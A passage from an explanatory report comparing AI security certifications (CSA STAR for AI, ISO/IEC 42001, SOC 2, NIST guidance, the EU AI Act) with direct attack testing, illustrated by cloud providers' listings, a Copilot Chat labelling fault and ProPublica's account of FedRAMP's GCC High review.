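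The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Google* also have no AI entry for Workspace, which includes Google's email and documents. Google Cloud's Valid-AI-ted badge is for the ordinary cloud questionnaire, and the "AI" in its name refers to the software that graded the answers. A customer could easily mistake the badge for evidence about Google's AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Amazon* also contain only cloud entries. Participation is voluntary, and both Google and Amazon have reported ISO/IEC 42001 certification that does not appear in their listings, so the missing AI entries do not show that their AI is less secure than Microsoft's.

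The registry can also display AIUC-1 certification. According to IT Brief Australia, the mark identifies providers whose AI agents have undergone a third-party assessment. None of the three providers displayed it on the dates in the table.

A product can have a level 2 entry and still have security flaws, as Microsoft 365 shows. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and dates the AI questionnaire to 18 November 2025. About two months later, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails. The Cato team reported the three ReLeak flaws the following summer.

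The listing can be accurate despite these flaws. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), presents the award as recognition of the company's transparency and governance, and says the questionnaires met the alliance's standards for completeness and clarity. A company can meet all of these standards and still release software with a serious flaw.

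### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and tests of attacks

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor might ask who is responsible for an AI product, how the organisation assessed its risks, and what it did about them. The standard covers how the organisation works, so a certificate does not mean that the auditor tested the product by attacking it.

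For a *SOC 2* report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to 12 months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A Type II report therefore usually gives a customer more information than a certificate, but only about the systems and controls in its scope. Under the alliance's guidelines, auditors should check whether that scope included risks specific to AI.

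The providers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover named services:

- **Amazon:** AWS lists Amazon Bedrock, the business assistant Amazon Q Business, and two services that extract text from documents and transcribe speech.
- **Microsoft:** Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* names the two services in its title, and the alliance's registry adds Microsoft 365.
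- **Google:** Google Cloud listed Gemini for Google Cloud, its set of AI assistants for cloud users, as compliant with both ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 in 2025.

A customer should not assume that these certificates cover similarly named products. Gemini for Google Cloud is a different product from the platform where customers deploy their own models and agents, and it was in that platform that Unit 42 found the overly broad default account. Customers who use AgentCore should also ask Amazon whether the Bedrock certificate covers it.

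Amazon's follow-up audit in November 2025 produced no findings. By then, Amazon had known about the gap in AgentCore's sandbox for about two months and had not yet found a lasting fix. Even if the audit covered AgentCore, the two facts are consistent, because an auditor could confirm that Amazon had a process for handling reported flaws without checking whether each fix worked.

The fault that let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails illustrates the difference between auditing a process, auditing controls over time, and testing a product.

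| Type of check | Question an auditor or tester might ask | Would it have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Management audit, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Has the company assessed the risk of Copilot reading confidential email and made someone responsible for it? | Probably not |
| Audit of controls over a period, such as SOC 2 Type II | Did staff test and approve changes to Copilot as the company's rules require? | Perhaps, if the sample included the faulty change and its test records were inadequate |
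| Direct test | Does Copilot refuse to summarise a labelled email in each folder? | Yes, if the tester tried Sent Items or Drafts while the fault was present |

Certification is also limited because auditors usually check only samples. Suppose 5% of a company's software changes skipped a required security test. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random would have about a 28% chance of picking none that skipped it (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Tools that collect evidence automatically, such as AWS Assurance, could let auditors check every change, but only for whether the test took place, not whether it was a good test.

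EY CertifyPoint, which certified AWS against the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, states on the certificate that sampling has inherent limitations and that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

Direct tests can show that an attack works today, but they reveal little about whether the company will notice future mistakes, which a management audit is better suited to assess. A customer with a high-risk agent needs both kinds of evidence, and should ask for attack test results separately because neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 guarantees them.

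### Voluntary guidance and binding law

The ISO standards, SOC 2 and STAR for AI are voluntary, although a customer can require any of them in a contract. NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, organises risk management under the headings govern, map, measure and manage (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). The framework covers security alongside aims such as fairness and privacy.

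NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. These suggestions are not a list of security controls, which explains why the alliance found so little overlap with its matrix. NIST leaves much of the detail on securing infrastructure to its other publications.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight. Colorado's original AI law let companies use compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. In January 2025, the federal government also withdrew an executive order that had promoted NIST's framework. The framework remained available after both changes, so companies that followed it for security reasons had no need to stop.

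The EU AI Act is binding law and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a system for managing known and foreseeable risks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* points out that the Act classifies systems by their potential harm to society, which differs from the risk to the company that uses them. An assistant that could leak all of a company's contracts might therefore be a serious security risk for that company without being high-risk under the Act. Bregkou found that the Act does not cover 85 of the controls in the alliance's matrix, so even a provider that must comply with the Act would need further security controls.

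### Compliance and actual security

Certification could improve security by making companies keep inventories, assign responsibility and fix problems by a deadline. It could also take up time that security staff would otherwise spend on those problems. Comparing the number of incidents at certified and uncertified companies would not by itself show whether certification helps, because large companies are more likely to seek certification, attract more attackers and may detect more of the attacks. A convincing comparison would have to account for these differences, and preferably follow the same companies before and after certification.

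The concern about paperwork is older than AI. *COMMAND* (2022) traces it to the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers. Vendors never widely adopted the Orange Book, and critics questioned whether it improved security. An international standard, the Common Criteria, later replaced it, but *COMMAND* argues that this standard also encourages companies to focus on documents, probably at the expense of security. This is a judgement about earlier schemes, not a measurement of their effects.

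A more detailed example comes from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation into its review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office services for sensitive government data. The reporters drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. They described the review as follows:

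- **Early 2020:** The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use, after an assessment by a firm that Microsoft had hired. FedRAMP began its review that April.
- **2020 to 2023:** FedRAMP repeatedly asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted data as it moved between servers. It started with email and never received the detail it wanted.
- **October 2023:** FedRAMP ended the review after 480 hours of work and 18 technical meetings.
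- **Summer 2024:** A new director restarted the review with a different team.
- **26 December 2024:** FedRAMP authorised GCC High with conditions.

The second team managed to examine only two services, email and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product largely because agencies already depended on it and a refusal would have disrupted their work. Agencies had been free to adopt the product during the review, so the long delay made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse.

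Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had fixed problems where possible, and had never received the second team's conclusions. John Bergin, its main contact with the programme, blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams. FedRAMP's staff replied that they had asked for nothing unusual, and former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft says it has met the conditions of the authorisation. Its published account stresses that authorisation requires continuous monitoring and that each agency makes the final decision on whether to accept the risk.

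The outside assessors had a conflict of interest, since the company under review chose and paid them. A former FedRAMP reviewer says two firms privately told the programme they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. One, Kratos, says it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and the other, Coalfire, declined to answer questions. The agency that houses FedRAMP says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. Companies also commonly choose and pay their assessors in commercial certification and in reviews like NCC Group's.

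The GCC High case concerns missing evidence and is not specific to AI. ProPublica does not report a break-in that a stricter review would have prevented. But FedRAMP had authorised GCC, the cheaper government version of the same services, before attackers stole US officials' email from it in 2023. That authorisation had not revealed the old signing key or the software flaw that made the theft possible.

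The review of GCC High did produce useful information. One FedRAMP reviewer said that each time the team could look inside part of the system, it found a problem. FedRAMP attached a report to the authorisation, listing the deficiencies and warning of unknown risks. The authorisation alone did not show the reviewers' doubts, so an agency had to read the report to learn of them and ask Microsoft about them.
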